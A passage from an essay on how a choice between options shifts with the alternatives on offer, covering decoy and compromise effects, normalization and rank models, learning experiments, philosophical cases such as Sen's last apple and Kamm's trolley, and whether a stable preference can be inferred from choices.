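| Whole options divided by their sum | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| Range normalization of each attribute | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.20, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Pairwise normalization | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.17, 2.11 | 2.13, 2.08 |

Range normalization gives no compromise effect in this example because C widens both ranges equally. Pairwise normalization gives both effects without adjustable parameters. It also lets a decoy matter when its attributes lie inside the existing ranges, as the second decoy did in Daviet and Webb's experiment.

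For a choice between two options with two attributes, Landry and Webb prove that their rule, pairwise normalization, always picks the option with the larger product of scores. An observer who saw only such choices could describe them perfectly with a fixed value for each option. A third attribute can make that impossible. Suppose three options score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three attributes. The first beats the second on two of the three attributes, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. Pairwise normalization predicts that a person will prefer the option that wins on two attributes in each pair, so the preferences go in a circle. In a 1954 experiment by May, which Landry and Webb cite, 17 of 62 people had a circular preference of this kind among three hypothetical spouses, and nobody had a circle in the opposite direction. The Bradley-Terry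 model can't represent such a circle, even when the person makes no errors.

### Building up evidence one comparison at a time

Accumulation models describe the process of deciding, whereas normalization describes only the result of a calculation. In an accumulation model, a person makes a series of small comparisons, each adding evidence for an option, and stops when one option is far enough ahead. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) bases each step of its model on studies of how people look at options before choosing.

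In the model, a person choosing a car might begin with the price of a Ford. People are more likely to evaluate an attribute value, such as a price, when other values in working memory are close to it. This assumption is based on eye-tracking studies, which find that people look more often at similar options. The person then compares the Ford's price with another price, either of a car on offer or of one remembered from an earlier visit. If the Ford wins, it gains one unit of evidence, however much cheaper it is. The size of the difference affects only the chance of winning. In the simulations, a 10% advantage wins half the time and a 20% advantage almost always. The person repeats these steps until the evidence for the leading car exceeds the average for all the cars by a set amount. With the settings in the paper, this takes 2.5 comparisons on average.

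A decoy can help its target in this process because people often compare similar options, and the target wins those comparisons. They less often make the comparisons that would favor the competitor. In an eye-tracking experiment by the same researchers, participants looked back and forth most often between the target and the decoy, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that looking changed what they chose.

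Remembered amounts can have the same influence as the options on offer. If someone has £1, £2 and £7 in mind, £5 beats two of the three. Noguchi and Stewart describe an experiment in which shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a 55% chance of 50p and a 15% chance of £1.50. The more prices on a shopper's receipt that fell between 50p and £1.50, the more likely the shopper was to choose the 15% chance of £1.50. In the model, £1.50 beats each of those prices and 50p beats none of them.

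In the model, people remember prices and fuel economy, but they work out how good a car seems from a new series of comparisons each time. No option has an absolute value, so two people with the same tastes could choose differently because they had been to different shops.

If the effects depend on which options people compare, anything that directs people's attention should change them. *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023) presents a model that assumes people spend longer comparing similar options. In simulations, that assumption is enough to produce the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. The paper uses the model to explain why changing the position of options on a screen can cancel or reverse the effects. This explanation would fit Hasan and colleagues' finding that the attraction effect was weakest when the competitor was between the target and the decoy, because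 that arrangement may discourage people from comparing the target with the decoy. Hasan and colleagues did not track eye movements to check this.

### Why a brain might store relative values

The main argument that relative values are useful is the efficient coding hypothesis, which says that neurons should use their limited signals to carry as much information as possible. Suppose a neuron can fire up to 100 times a second, and noise hides any difference smaller than 5 spikes. If 100 spikes stand for $1,000, lunches at $8 and $12 produce 0.8 and 1.2 spikes, and the brain can't tell them apart. If 100 spikes stand for $20 while the person is choosing lunch, the same prices produce 40 and 60 spikes. The brain can widen the scale again to compare computers.

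The drawback is that a signal no longer has a constant meaning. Sixty spikes could stand for a $12 lunch or a $600 computer, depending on the scale in use. This isn't a problem when a person is comparing lunches with other lunches. But if the brain stores the 60 without the scale, a comparison between options from different settings may be badly wrong.

Efficient coding explains why the brain might rescale values, but not which formula it would use. Landry and Webb cite work showing that division minimizes mistakes under certain biological limits, and recordings in which the neural activity for one option fell as another's value rose. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, reply that divisive normalization is well established for perception but has little support in brain areas that deal with value. They cite several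 monkey and human studies in which recordings from those areas fit range normalization better.

### Values learned in one setting and used in another

Learning experiments can directly test the drawback of computing value relative to the alternatives, because people learn about options in one set and then choose between options from different sets. Imagine four buttons. Two always appear together and give 1 point and 0 points. The other two appear together and give 10 and 9. In standard models of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), the learner moves a button's stored value some fraction of the way toward each reward received, so with repetition the stored value approaches the average reward. If the learner rescales each reward before storing it, the stored value approaches the average of the rescaled rewards instead.

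| Button | Points | Stored after range normalization | Stored after division by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, better | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First pair, worse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second pair, better | 10 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Second pair, worse | 9 | 0 | 0.47 |

Both rules lead the learner to the better button within each pair, but they fail when the learner has to choose between the button that pays 1 and the button that pays 9. Under range normalization, the learner has stored a high value for the first button and a low value for the second, because the first was the better of its pair and the second was the worse. The learner therefore picks 1 point over 9. Division leads to the same mistake and would even lead the learner to prefer 1 point to 10.

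People make a milder version of this mistake. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalyzed the choices of 800 people in an earlier experiment by Bavard and colleagues. In some pairs of symbols, one symbol gave 10 points three quarters of the time and the other a quarter of the time. In other pairs, the odds were the same but the reward was 1 point. Participants later had to choose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, which averaged 2.5 points, and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, which averaged 0.75. They chose the 10-point symbol only 42% of the time. That figure should have been far above 50% if they had learned the averages accurately, and far below 50% if they had remembered only which symbol was better in each pair.

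### Testing the sum against the range

Bavard and Palminteri designed eight experiments with 500 people in total to separate the two formulas. In the main version, participants learned about symbols in sets of two or three. The average payments were 14 and 50 points in one set, 14, 32 and 50 in another, 14 and 86 in a third, and 14, 50 and 86 in the last. Participants saw the payments for every symbol after each choice. Later, they chose between all possible pairs of symbols without learning the results. The symbols worth 50 points show how the predictions differ:

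| Set in which people learned the 50-point symbol | Predicted value, division by the sum | Predicted value, range normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 50 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 14, 32, 50 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 14, 50, 86 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

In the first experiment, with 50 people, the best symbols from sets of three did at least as well as the best symbols from pairs, and the 86-point symbol did significantly better. This contradicts division by the sum, which implies that a symbol should seem worse when people have learned about it in a larger set, even if it was the best one there. The range formula also predicted participants' later choices more accurately than division by the sum did. When participants rated the symbols from 0 to 100, their ratings followed the same pattern as their choices.

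However, Bavard and Palminteri had to modify the range formula to fit the results. Participants valued the middle symbols almost as low as the worst ones, not halfway between the worst and the best. Raising the normalized value to a power of about 3 captures this, since 0.5 becomes roughly 0.13. The range formula also implies that the best symbols from all the sets seem equally good, but participants chose those worth 86 more often than those worth 50. They had evidently kept some information about the absolute amounts.

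These experiments tested payments that people learned from experience, in sets of at most three. They don't rule out division when people read descriptions of options with several attributes, and Daviet and Webb found evidence for it in that setting.

### A reward for reaching the goal

Molinaro and Collins propose that people don't rescale payments at all. In their model, people add a private reward for having picked the best option available:

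subjective reward = ω × (1 if the choice was the best available, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × payment

Payments are scaled so that the largest possible payment is 1, and ω is the weight on reaching the goal. Payments of 1 and 9 points become 0.1 and 0.9. The 1-point button was the best in its pair, so its stored value is ω + 0.1(1 − ω), while the 9-point button's is 0.9(1 − ω). The learner therefore wrongly chooses the 1-point button over the 9-point button only if ω is greater than about 0.44. Molinaro and Collins estimated average weights of 0.46 to 0.56 in four data sets, so a typical participant would be close to this threshold. Unlike complete range normalization, this model includes the absolute payment in the stored value.

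In their own experiment, 50 participants learned about two sets of three symbols. In both sets, the symbols were worth 14, 50 and 86 points on average. In the first set, the middle symbol often appeared with only the worst one, so it was often the best available, while in the second set it often appeared with only the best one. Range normalization over each whole set predicts no preference between the two middle symbols, because they had the same average value and their sets had the same range. When the two appeared together, participants chose the one from the first set 76% of the time. They estimated its average value at 56 points and the other's at 39. A second sample of 55 people gave the same results.

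Range normalization might still explain these results if participants treated each pair as a separate context, because the middle symbol would then have been at the top of its range in some pairs and at the bottom in others. To discourage participants from treating the pairs separately, Molinaro and Collins ran a further study with 50 people in which the unavailable symbol and its payment stayed on the screen. The results were the same, though participants could have ignored the symbol they couldn't choose.

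One of Bavard and Palminteri's own results also fits the goal account. In their last two experiments, the best symbol in some sets was often visible but unavailable, which made the middle symbol the best choice. Participants then valued the middle symbol much more. Bavard and Palminteri suggest that people pay more attention to payments they actually receive, which would also explain this result.

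Older data don't clearly favor either model. The goal model fitted the 800-person data best overall, but range normalization had a slight advantage in a 60-person data set. In the 800-person data, the estimated weight on the goal was higher when people saw the payments for both symbols and when each pair appeared in its own block. These conditions make it easier to learn which symbol in a pair is better, but they may also make later choices across pairs worse.

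### A third option that is always inferior

Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025), in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, asked whether a poor option affects people while they learn, while they choose, or both. They tested 30 people in a laboratory and 68 online. In each of 48 rounds, participants learned the values of three colored coins, one at a time, from clouds of moving dots. The best coin was worth 50 or 55 points, the second-best 5 points less, and the third either 18 or 40. Participants estimated each coin's value, then chose between pairs of coins and among all three.

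When the third coin was worth 40, participants gave lower estimates for both of the better coins. But the third coin's value had no significant average effect on how often they chose the best coin over the second-best, and its presence at the moment of choice made no detectable difference either. The third coin therefore seems to have had its effect during learning, as background context. Some participants' estimates of the two better coins moved further apart while others' moved closer together, and their choices tended to change to match. With only 30 people, the laboratory experiment also had little power to detect a small average effect.

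Dividing by the sum would explain the lower estimates, but not why some participants got better at telling the two good coins apart when the third was worth more. Range normalization would explain the improvement but not the lower estimates. (The range formula in this study divides each value by a term that grows with the range. The formula that Bavard and Palminteri used would leave the best coin at 1 whatever the third was worth, which doesn't match the lower estimates either.)

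Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos therefore proposed a model based on rank, closely related to Noguchi and Stewart's. People repeatedly compare remembered values in pairs, with some error, and a coin's stored value is the number of comparisons it wins. As in the other rank model, the comparisons use absolute amounts, but the result keeps only the number of wins. A third coin worth 40 wins more often than one worth 18, which lowers the totals of both better coins. The gap between those two can grow or shrink, depending on how often the person compares each pair, and this flexibility helps the model fit people who moved in opposite directions. The model gave the best fit for 53% of the laboratory participants and 65% of those online. However, the experiment included no choices between coins from different rounds, which would have shown more directly what participants had stored.

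People can also change how much they rely on relative values. Molinaro and Collins describe an experiment by Hayes and Wedell in which some participants occasionally rated how they felt about the options, while others rated how large a reward they expected. Those who rated the expected reward were less influenced by the original context when they later chose between options from different sets. Molinaro and Collins also cite an experiment by Juechems and colleagues in which practice with choices that mixed options from different sets reduced the influence of context. A strict limit on neural signals would not explain these effects. But Bavard and Palminteri, reviewing similar studies, note that even when people shifted toward absolute values, they never became fully independent of context.

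## When it is reasonable for value to depend on the alternatives

Storing relative values may save the brain effort and still lead a person to choose 1 point over 9, which is plainly a mistake. But philosophers and economists have collected cases in which a sensible person reverses their ranking of two options when a third appears. They disagree about whether these cases refute the consistency conditions described earlier or only involve badly described options.

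### Learning from what is on offer

In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Luce and the game theorist Howard Raiffa describe a man looking for dinner in a strange city. The waiter at a modest restaurant offers him salmon or steak. The man would order steak in a first-rate restaurant, but he doesn't trust this one, so he orders salmon. The waiter then comes back to say that snails and frogs' legs are also available. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak. Morgenbesser's diner made the same kind of switch on hearing about the cherry pie, but this man has a reason, because in his experience only good restaurants serve frogs' legs.

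Suppose that salmon is worth 5 to him anywhere, while steak is worth 10 in a good restaurant and nothing in a bad one. He believes that 40 restaurants in 100 are good, and that 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones serve frogs' legs. While he thinks this restaurant doesn't serve them, the chance that it is good is 16 in 70, or 23%, so the steak is worth 2.3. Once he learns that it does, the chance is 24 in 30, or 80%, and the steak is worth 8, although his tastes haven't changed.

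*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) gives a similar example. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea instead of going home. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, they might have gone home, because the offer of cocaine reveals something about the acquaintance.

Information of this kind remains relevant after the option that provided it is gone. If the kitchen runs out of frogs' legs, the man still has good reason to order steak. Someone who switches back as soon as the third option disappears can't be relying only on what they learned from it.

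In 1995 the marketing scholar Birger Wernerfelt applied similar reasoning to the compromise effect. He suggested that shoppers often know how their tastes compare with other people's, but not how much money an extra feature is worth to them. If a shop stocks models for all its customers, someone who takes an average number of photographs can infer that a mid-range camera will suit them. When the shop adds a $470 camera, the previous top model, at $240, becomes the middle one, which gives this person some reason to choose it. This explanation fits ordinary shopping better than it fits laboratory experiments. In one of Simonson and Tversky's camera experiments, everyone examined five models before choosing, so both groups had the same information about the market, yet the middle camera still gained.

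### When people are unsure of their own estimates

A third option may be useful even to someone who already knows everything about the products. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, start from the fact that people can't calculate values exactly. In their model, a person choosing between gambles roughly estimates what each is worth and also notices which has the better chance of winning and which has the bigger prize. The person then combines both kinds of evidence and picks the gamble with the highest expected value.

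The comparisons alone are informative. Consider two gambles from an earlier experiment by Wedell, an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, with a decoy, a 78% chance of $10. Suppose someone can see how the gambles rank on each attribute but can't read the numbers. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that in this person's experience chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, prizes evenly from $0 to $20, and the two are unrelated. The table shows what gambles with each pair of ranks would be worth on average.

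| Gamble | Ranks on chance and prize, without the decoy | Average value | Ranks with the decoy | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% chance of $12 | 1st, 2nd | $4.44 | 1st, 2nd | $7.50 |
| 67% chance of $15 | 2nd, 1st | $4.44 | 3rd, 1st | $3.75 |
| 78% chance of $10 | not offered | | 2nd, 3rd | $2.50 |

The ranks favor neither gamble until the decoy is added, and then they strongly favor the first, which never ranks below second. The same reasoning produces a compromise effect, because a gamble that ranks second on both attributes averages $5.00, while the two extremes average $3.75 each.

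Someone who could multiply accurately would know that the two original gambles are worth $9.96 and $10.05, and would ignore the ranks. Howes and colleagues' model likewise predicts no reversals when calculation is perfect. As calculation becomes less reliable, the model predicts more reversals, and a simulated person who uses the ranks earns more than one who relies on calculation alone. The model also reproduced Wedell's results to within 1.2 percentage points on average, including the lack of an effect when the decoy's prize was smaller than the other two. But the researchers had adjusted three of the model's settings to fit those results. When they fitted it only to the switches in the opposite direction, it predicted a larger attraction effect than Wedell had found.

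Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, points out that adding a random error to each option's fixed value isn't enough to explain these reversals, because the result is a random utility model and satisfies regularity. In Howes and colleagues' model, the person also revises their estimates of the first two options after comparing them with the third. Natenzon suggests that limited sampling might also explain choices that biologists have called irrational in female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls.

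The argument depends on which options a person usually encounters. If a better chance of winning always came with a smaller prize, so that every gamble had the same expected value, ranking well on both attributes would no longer indicate a good gamble. Howes and colleagues' model predicts that the attraction effect would then reverse. It predicts the usual effect as long as the correlation between the chance of winning and the size of the prize is weaker than about −0.9.

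### The last apple

Sen's best-known example involves no uncertainty. A guest at a dinner party politely declines the last apple in the fruit bowl, but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest learns nothing about the first apple from the presence of the second, but can now take one without leaving the other guests with none.

Someone who saw only the choices could easily mistake good manners for a decoy effect. Suppose that 10 guests in 100 would take an apple if there were only one, while 60 would take one if there were two, with half choosing each. The share choosing the first apple rises from 10% to 30% when the second is available, which violates regularity. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He also points out that a person who goes without food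 is fasting only if they could have eaten.

Defenders of value maximisation usually reply that Sen's description of the options is incomplete. On their account, the guest prefers taking an apple and leaving one to going without, and prefers going without to taking the last apple. This ranking explains both choices. Sen himself made a related distinction in 1997, between what finally happens and a fuller outcome that includes how it came about. For example, a guest at a garden party may hope to end up in the most comfortable chair but refuse to grab it.

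*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) formalizes this idea by letting the value of a decision depend both on what happens and on what would have happened otherwise. For example, a doctor may think a death after surgery is worse if the patient would have survived without it. A person can have consistent preferences over outcomes described this way, yet their choices may look inconsistent to an observer who records only what happened. The choices may even form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. Such cycles can appear even when every choice is between two options whose outcomes are independent.

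Redescription can make any pattern of choices consistent. Morgenbesser's diner could claim to like apple pie when there is no cherry and to dislike it when there is. If the description of a pie always includes the other pies available, three pies become nine options, because each can appear in two different pairs and in the full set of three. None of the nine appears in more than one choice set, so no two choices can conflict.

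In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than climb in the Alps, because climbing frightens him. But he would rather climb than stay at home, because turning down the climb would be cowardly. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, then staying at home after refusing to climb differs from staying at home when Rome was the only alternative, and Maurice's preferences are consistent. By the same test, leaving other guests without an apple counts as a real difference, but the absence of cherry pie does not.

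Broome's rule makes consistency a meaningful requirement again, but to apply it we have to decide which reasons are good. So, as Sen argued, choices alone can't establish whether a person is consistent. People who think that no preference is irrational in itself can't use the rule, because for them any difference could justify a preference. Redescribing the options also creates a practical problem, because nobody can offer the guest a choice between taking the last apple in a bowl and taking an apple from the same bowl that isn't the last. An observer therefore has to infer part of the guest's ranking from something other than choices.

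### Rescues and permissions

In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton described a moral puzzle he called the all or nothing problem. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer, 2019) discusses a case in which two children face a deadly threat. A bystander can do nothing, save one child and lose both arms, or save both children and lose both arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one child seems wrong because saving the other would require no further sacrifice. Saving one child would have been heroic if the bystander could not have saved both, so the chance to save both makes the same rescue seem wrong.

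No fixed set of scores can produce these judgments if the permissible acts are the ones with the highest score. When the bystander can save only one child, doing nothing and saving one are both permissible, so they must tie. When the bystander can save both, doing nothing is permissible and saving one is not, so the two can't tie.

When a ranking of acts is incomplete, which acts are permissible can depend on the choice set even though every comparison between two acts stays the same. Suppose a bystander can save one or both of two children at some sacrifice to herself. Taking that sacrifice into account, saving both is better than saving one, and doing nothing is neither better nor worse than either rescue. If an act is wrong exactly when a better one is available, saving one child is permissible when the only alternative is to do nothing, but wrong when the bystander could also save both.

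Horton is more concerned with what follows if the bystander won't save both. If doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong, it seems a person who won't save both ought to save neither, which is hard to believe. His solution is that anyone willing to give up their arms for one child can't use that sacrifice as an excuse for not saving the other, and so ought to save both. If they won't, they should do the next best thing and save one. Pummer objects that no sacrifice anyone actually makes for others would then go beyond their duty, because making it shows that they were willing. It also seems odd that generous people would be required to do more than selfish ones.

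Pummer instead denies that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, a person ought to choose the permissible one over the wrong one. In his example, a person can do nothing, die horribly to save a hundred children, or die in the same way to save those hundred and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Doing nothing is permissible, and saving only the hundred is wrong. But it would be absurd to say that someone who won't save the foot must let the hundred children die. Pummer concludes that people can have conditional permission to do the next best thing if they aren't going to do the best.

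Frances Kamm described a case in which an extra option makes a wrong act permissible. A trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can stop it only by throwing someone in front of it, which would paralyze that person. This seems wrong. Now suppose the bystander could also divert the trolley so that it kills that same person instead of the five, which would seem permissible if throwing the person weren't an option. With both options available, throwing the person seems permissible and diverting the trolley seems wrong, because it is better for the person to be paralyzed than killed. Kamm calls this secondary permissibility. If the options are described the same way in both cases, even an incomplete ranking of them can't account for this, because throwing the person was impermissible when the alternative was doing nothing, and doing nothing is still available in the second case.

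Kamm also defends a broader claim, the principle of contextual interaction, which says that a morally relevant factor may count differently depending on what accompanies it. For example, the difference between killing and letting die might matter a great deal in one pair of cases and not at all in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses the principle alongside Shelly Kagan's criticism of the assumption that we can judge an act by adding up the separate effects of its good and bad features. Because "context" here includes all the other features of a case, the principle makes an act's value depend on the alternatives only when they are among the features that matter, as they are with the trolley.

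### Comparative value and transitivity

A more radical possibility is that outcomes have no value apart from comparisons. *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin, 2014) contrasts two views. On the internal aspects view, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. If A, B and C have 9, 7 and 4 units of goodness, then A is better than B, B is better than C, and A must be better than C, as transitivity requires. IIA also holds, because C doesn't affect the scores of A and B. On the essentially comparative view, the factors relevant to comparing two alternatives "may vary depending on the alternatives being compared" (Temkin, quoted in Dancy, 2005, *Essentially Comparative Concepts*), so transitivity can fail.

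Temkin's main argument starts from two preferences about pain. He has questioned thousands of people, and he estimates that more than 95% prefer a given pain to a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. He estimates that more than 95% also prefer a long life with 16 mosquito bites a month and no torture to one with 15 bites a month and two years of torture. But applying the first preference repeatedly leads from torture to mosquito bites in small steps, each for the worse. If betterness is transitive, the life with torture is better than the life with one extra bite a month, which contradicts the second preference.

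The argument requires very long lives. If each step makes the pain 5% milder and doubles its length, it takes 90 steps to reach a hundredth of the original intensity. By then, two years of pain have become about 2.5 × 10²⁷ years, and people's judgments about such a length of time may be unreliable. Temkin replies that the same problem arises when many people suffer at once instead of one person suffering for a long time.

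Broome holds that betterness is transitive by definition, so at least one of the other two judgments must be false. Many utilitarians accept that enough mosquito bites would be worse than torture. Temkin replies to Broome that anyone can define "better" that way, but the definition doesn't determine which outcome we have most reason to prefer. Temkin used to conclude that betterness is not transitive, but he now argues only that transitivity and the two judgments can't all be true, and that each is very hard to give up.

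Pairwise normalization can produce circular preferences from fixed scores, so such preferences don't require values to change with the comparison. On Temkin's view, the factors relevant to comparing two options may depend only on that pair, so a third option need not change the comparison. But a person with circular preferences among three options can't choose consistently from all three, because whichever one they pick loses to one of the others when those two are compared alone.

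Comparative views of this kind also have to specify what to compare an act with. Alastair Norcross, in *Morality by Degrees*, holds that context determines the appropriate alternative. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, argues that the context or the alternative is hard to specify, and that we can avoid this problem by stating which alternatives we mean.

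### Money pumps

The traditional argument against circular preferences is that they make a person easy to exploit. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each improvement. Starting with A, they pay to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. They now have A again and have lost $3. Philosophers call this a money pump. The philosopher Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that someone who foresaw the whole series could refuse the first exchange. Others have since designed money pumps that work even on people who plan ahead, but these need further assumptions about how such people reason.

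A trader could use a decoy in a similar way. Suppose a buyer prefers laptop A to laptop B, but prefers B when a worse version of B is also on offer. The trader displays the worse version, charges the buyer for switching to B, removes it, and charges again for switching back. The losses would be small if the buyer was nearly indifferent between A and B to begin with. This scheme wouldn't work on the man in Luce and Raiffa's restaurant, because he would still know that the restaurant serves frogs' legs after they were taken away.

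The polite guest is not safe from a money pump. The guest might pay a little for an apple while two are left, then pay to return it on discovering that nobody else can have one. The guest ends up with no apple and less money, but had a good reason for each payment. A money pump is evidence of a mistake only if the person has returned to a situation that is the same in every way that matters. To decide whether it is the same, we have to judge which differences matter, much as Broome's rule requires.

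### Options on a par

People also find some options hard to rank. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Suppose a student can't say whether a career in law would be better or worse than one in music. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year in the legal job would make law the better choice, but the student still can't rank them. Broome's explanation is that "better than" is vague, so in some cases there is no definite answer.

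If two options are on a par, a reasonable person may choose either. They may choose law on one occasion and music on another without having changed their mind, but they have to keep track of earlier choices. Someone who gives up the better-paid legal job for music, and later gives up music for the original legal job, ends up with $100 a year less for the same work, although neither step was unreasonable by itself.

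### Whether any of this excuses the attraction effect

The best defense of the attraction effect is that a decoy helps people who are unsure of their estimates. Farmer et al. (2016) found that the effect persists when choices have real consequences but disappears when the expected values are far apart, as we would expect if people use comparisons to choose between options that seem close in value. It also means mistakes do little harm, because decoys change choices mainly when the two best options are almost equally good. Farmer et al. conclude that the effect violates the assumptions of value-maximising models but leaves open the possibility that people choose optimally.

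However, this defends a habit more than any particular choice. Beating another option is a sign of quality when options arrive more or less at random. It means much less when a seller or an experimenter has added the decoy because the target beats it, and a buyer who realizes this should ignore the decoy. The defense also fits poorly with Frederick and colleagues' gambles, where the effect almost disappeared when people saw shaded wheels instead of percentages. A gamble's value should be harder to work out from a wheel, so people should have relied more on the decoy. The result fits the defense only if the wheels also made it harder to see which gamble had the better chance.

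Learning about the market can justify letting the alternatives affect what an option seems worth. A $429 bread maker may be evidence that $275 is a reasonable price for a slightly smaller one. This doesn't justify the choices in Simonson and Tversky's microwave experiment, because the participants had all seen the same ovens before choosing. Good manners usually don't justify such choices either. Simonson's students followed decoys more when they expected classmates to judge their choices, and someone who cares about this may reasonably want a choice that is easy to defend. But that concerns how the choice looks, and doesn't support the judgment that a beer chosen this way is better.

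The moral cases do little to justify decoy effects either. Saving only one child is wrong when you could save both because saving both is better, but a decoy is worse than the target and gives no reason to reject the competitor. In Kamm's trolley case, the extra option changes what the bystander is permitted to do to the person, whereas an inferior beer on the shelf makes no difference to anyone who ignores it. Temkin's view allows different factors to matter in different comparisons, but we would still need a reason why the decoy should affect a comparison between two other options.

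Parity is a more limited excuse for letting the alternatives affect a choice. In Hao and Lewis's hurricane example, plan A would save 10 people on average and plan B would save 9.9, but B could save more people if it worked. An official who considers the plans on a par may choose either, and does nothing wrong by choosing A after noticing that it beats a third plan. But the official can't give the third plan as a reason for preferring A to B, because a third plan slightly worse than B would have been an equally good reason to choose B.

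## Whether there is a stable preference to be learned

If a decoy gives people no reason to change their minds, anyone who switches because of one seems to have departed from a real preference, but it is hard to tell which choice was the departure. Suppose Maria chooses laptop B when a shop stocks only A and B, but chooses A when the shop also stocks D, a slower version of A. A friend buying her a laptop, or a system recommending one, has to work out whether she prefers A or B.

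One argument concludes that neither answer is right, because Maria has no fixed utility function for anyone to learn:

1. Choices between the same two options shift with the choice set.
2. A person with a fixed utility function would not shift in this way, apart from random error.
3. No choice set is a better guide than the others to what the person wants.
4. Therefore, no single utility function represents what the person prefers.

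### Testing the premises

Choices shift with the choice set, but mainly between options that are nearly equal, and the net shifts were small when Huber and colleagues, and separately Hao and Lewis, had the same people choose twice. Suppose a decoy turns one person's even split between two options into 60–40, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. If a decoy for the less popular option had the same effect on a pair that the person splits 80–20, it would cut the odds from 4 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, or 73–27, leaving the order unchanged. The order would reverse only for pairs split more evenly than 60–40, so Maria can waver between A and B and still firmly prefer both to a much worse laptop. The argument therefore shows at most that some pairs have no stable order.

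Whether the second premise holds depends on what kind of error people make. Random errors that don't depend on the other options can't produce a violation of regularity, but errors can depend on those options, as they do in Howes and colleagues' model. So people could violate regularity and still have a fixed function.

But this defense makes the function hard to find. Suppose the log odds of Maria choosing A over B equal the difference between their values plus a bias that depends on the choice set. When offered only A and B many times, she picks A half the time. When D is also available, she picks A in 60% of the cases where she chooses A or B. The log odds are 0 for the pair and about 0.41 for the larger set. If the pair is free of bias, A and B are equally good, but if the larger set is, A is better by about 0.41. More choices from the same two sets would not show which set, if either,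 is free of bias.

According to the third premise, nobody has this information, and some experiments support that premise. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses one in which students could go home with either a coffee mug or some money. Students who chose between the two valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others were given the mug first and said what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Being handed a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

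In other cases, one answer is plainly wrong. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy suppliers that sell an identical product at different tariffs. Customers confused by complicated tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest supplier, though they would presumably rather pay less. Maria's options have no such objective ranking. Comparing A with D might have taught her something about A, so her choice from the pair isn't necessarily the better guide, even though she doesn't want D.

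The conclusion also needs another step, because a utility function might exist even if no one can find it. Researchers have proposed several goals for a learner other than finding a function that fits every choice, and these goals lead to different conclusions about Maria.

### A true preference hidden by error

Many behavioral economists treat conflicting choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. In Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's version, the target is what someone would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

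Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) turned the idea into a statistical procedure. They imagined a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier, conflicting answers to questions about risky treatments. The doctor first fits a model in which the patient misjudges probabilities and gives losses extra weight, then removes both distortions from the model and uses it to choose the treatment.

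Infante and colleagues object that this approach assumes an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have identified the shell's faults, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would form its preferences. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with perfect knowledge, memory, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall, and he still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent. If he follows that feeling, he has made no error of reasoning, so removing Joe's errors need not remove the effect of the display.

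Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification doesn't require an inner agent. Beck bases it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. The purified preferences would then be ones Maria ought to have, whether or not they already exist in her mind.

This answers the psychological objection but leaves another. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) grants that people ought to have consistent preferences but argues that consistency often doesn't determine which ones. Suppose a row of flats runs from tacky to tasteful, with neighboring flats differing by as little as one golden door handle. A person who cares only whether a flat is tasteful may be indifferent between any two neighboring flats and still prefer the last to the first. To be consistent, they must prefer some flat to the one before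 it, but their taste doesn't determine which. Similarly, if someone has never settled how much commuting they would accept for a larger flat, the need for consistency doesn't settle it. Thoma adds that analysts tend to fill such gaps with their own values, for example by assuming that people really want the healthier snack.

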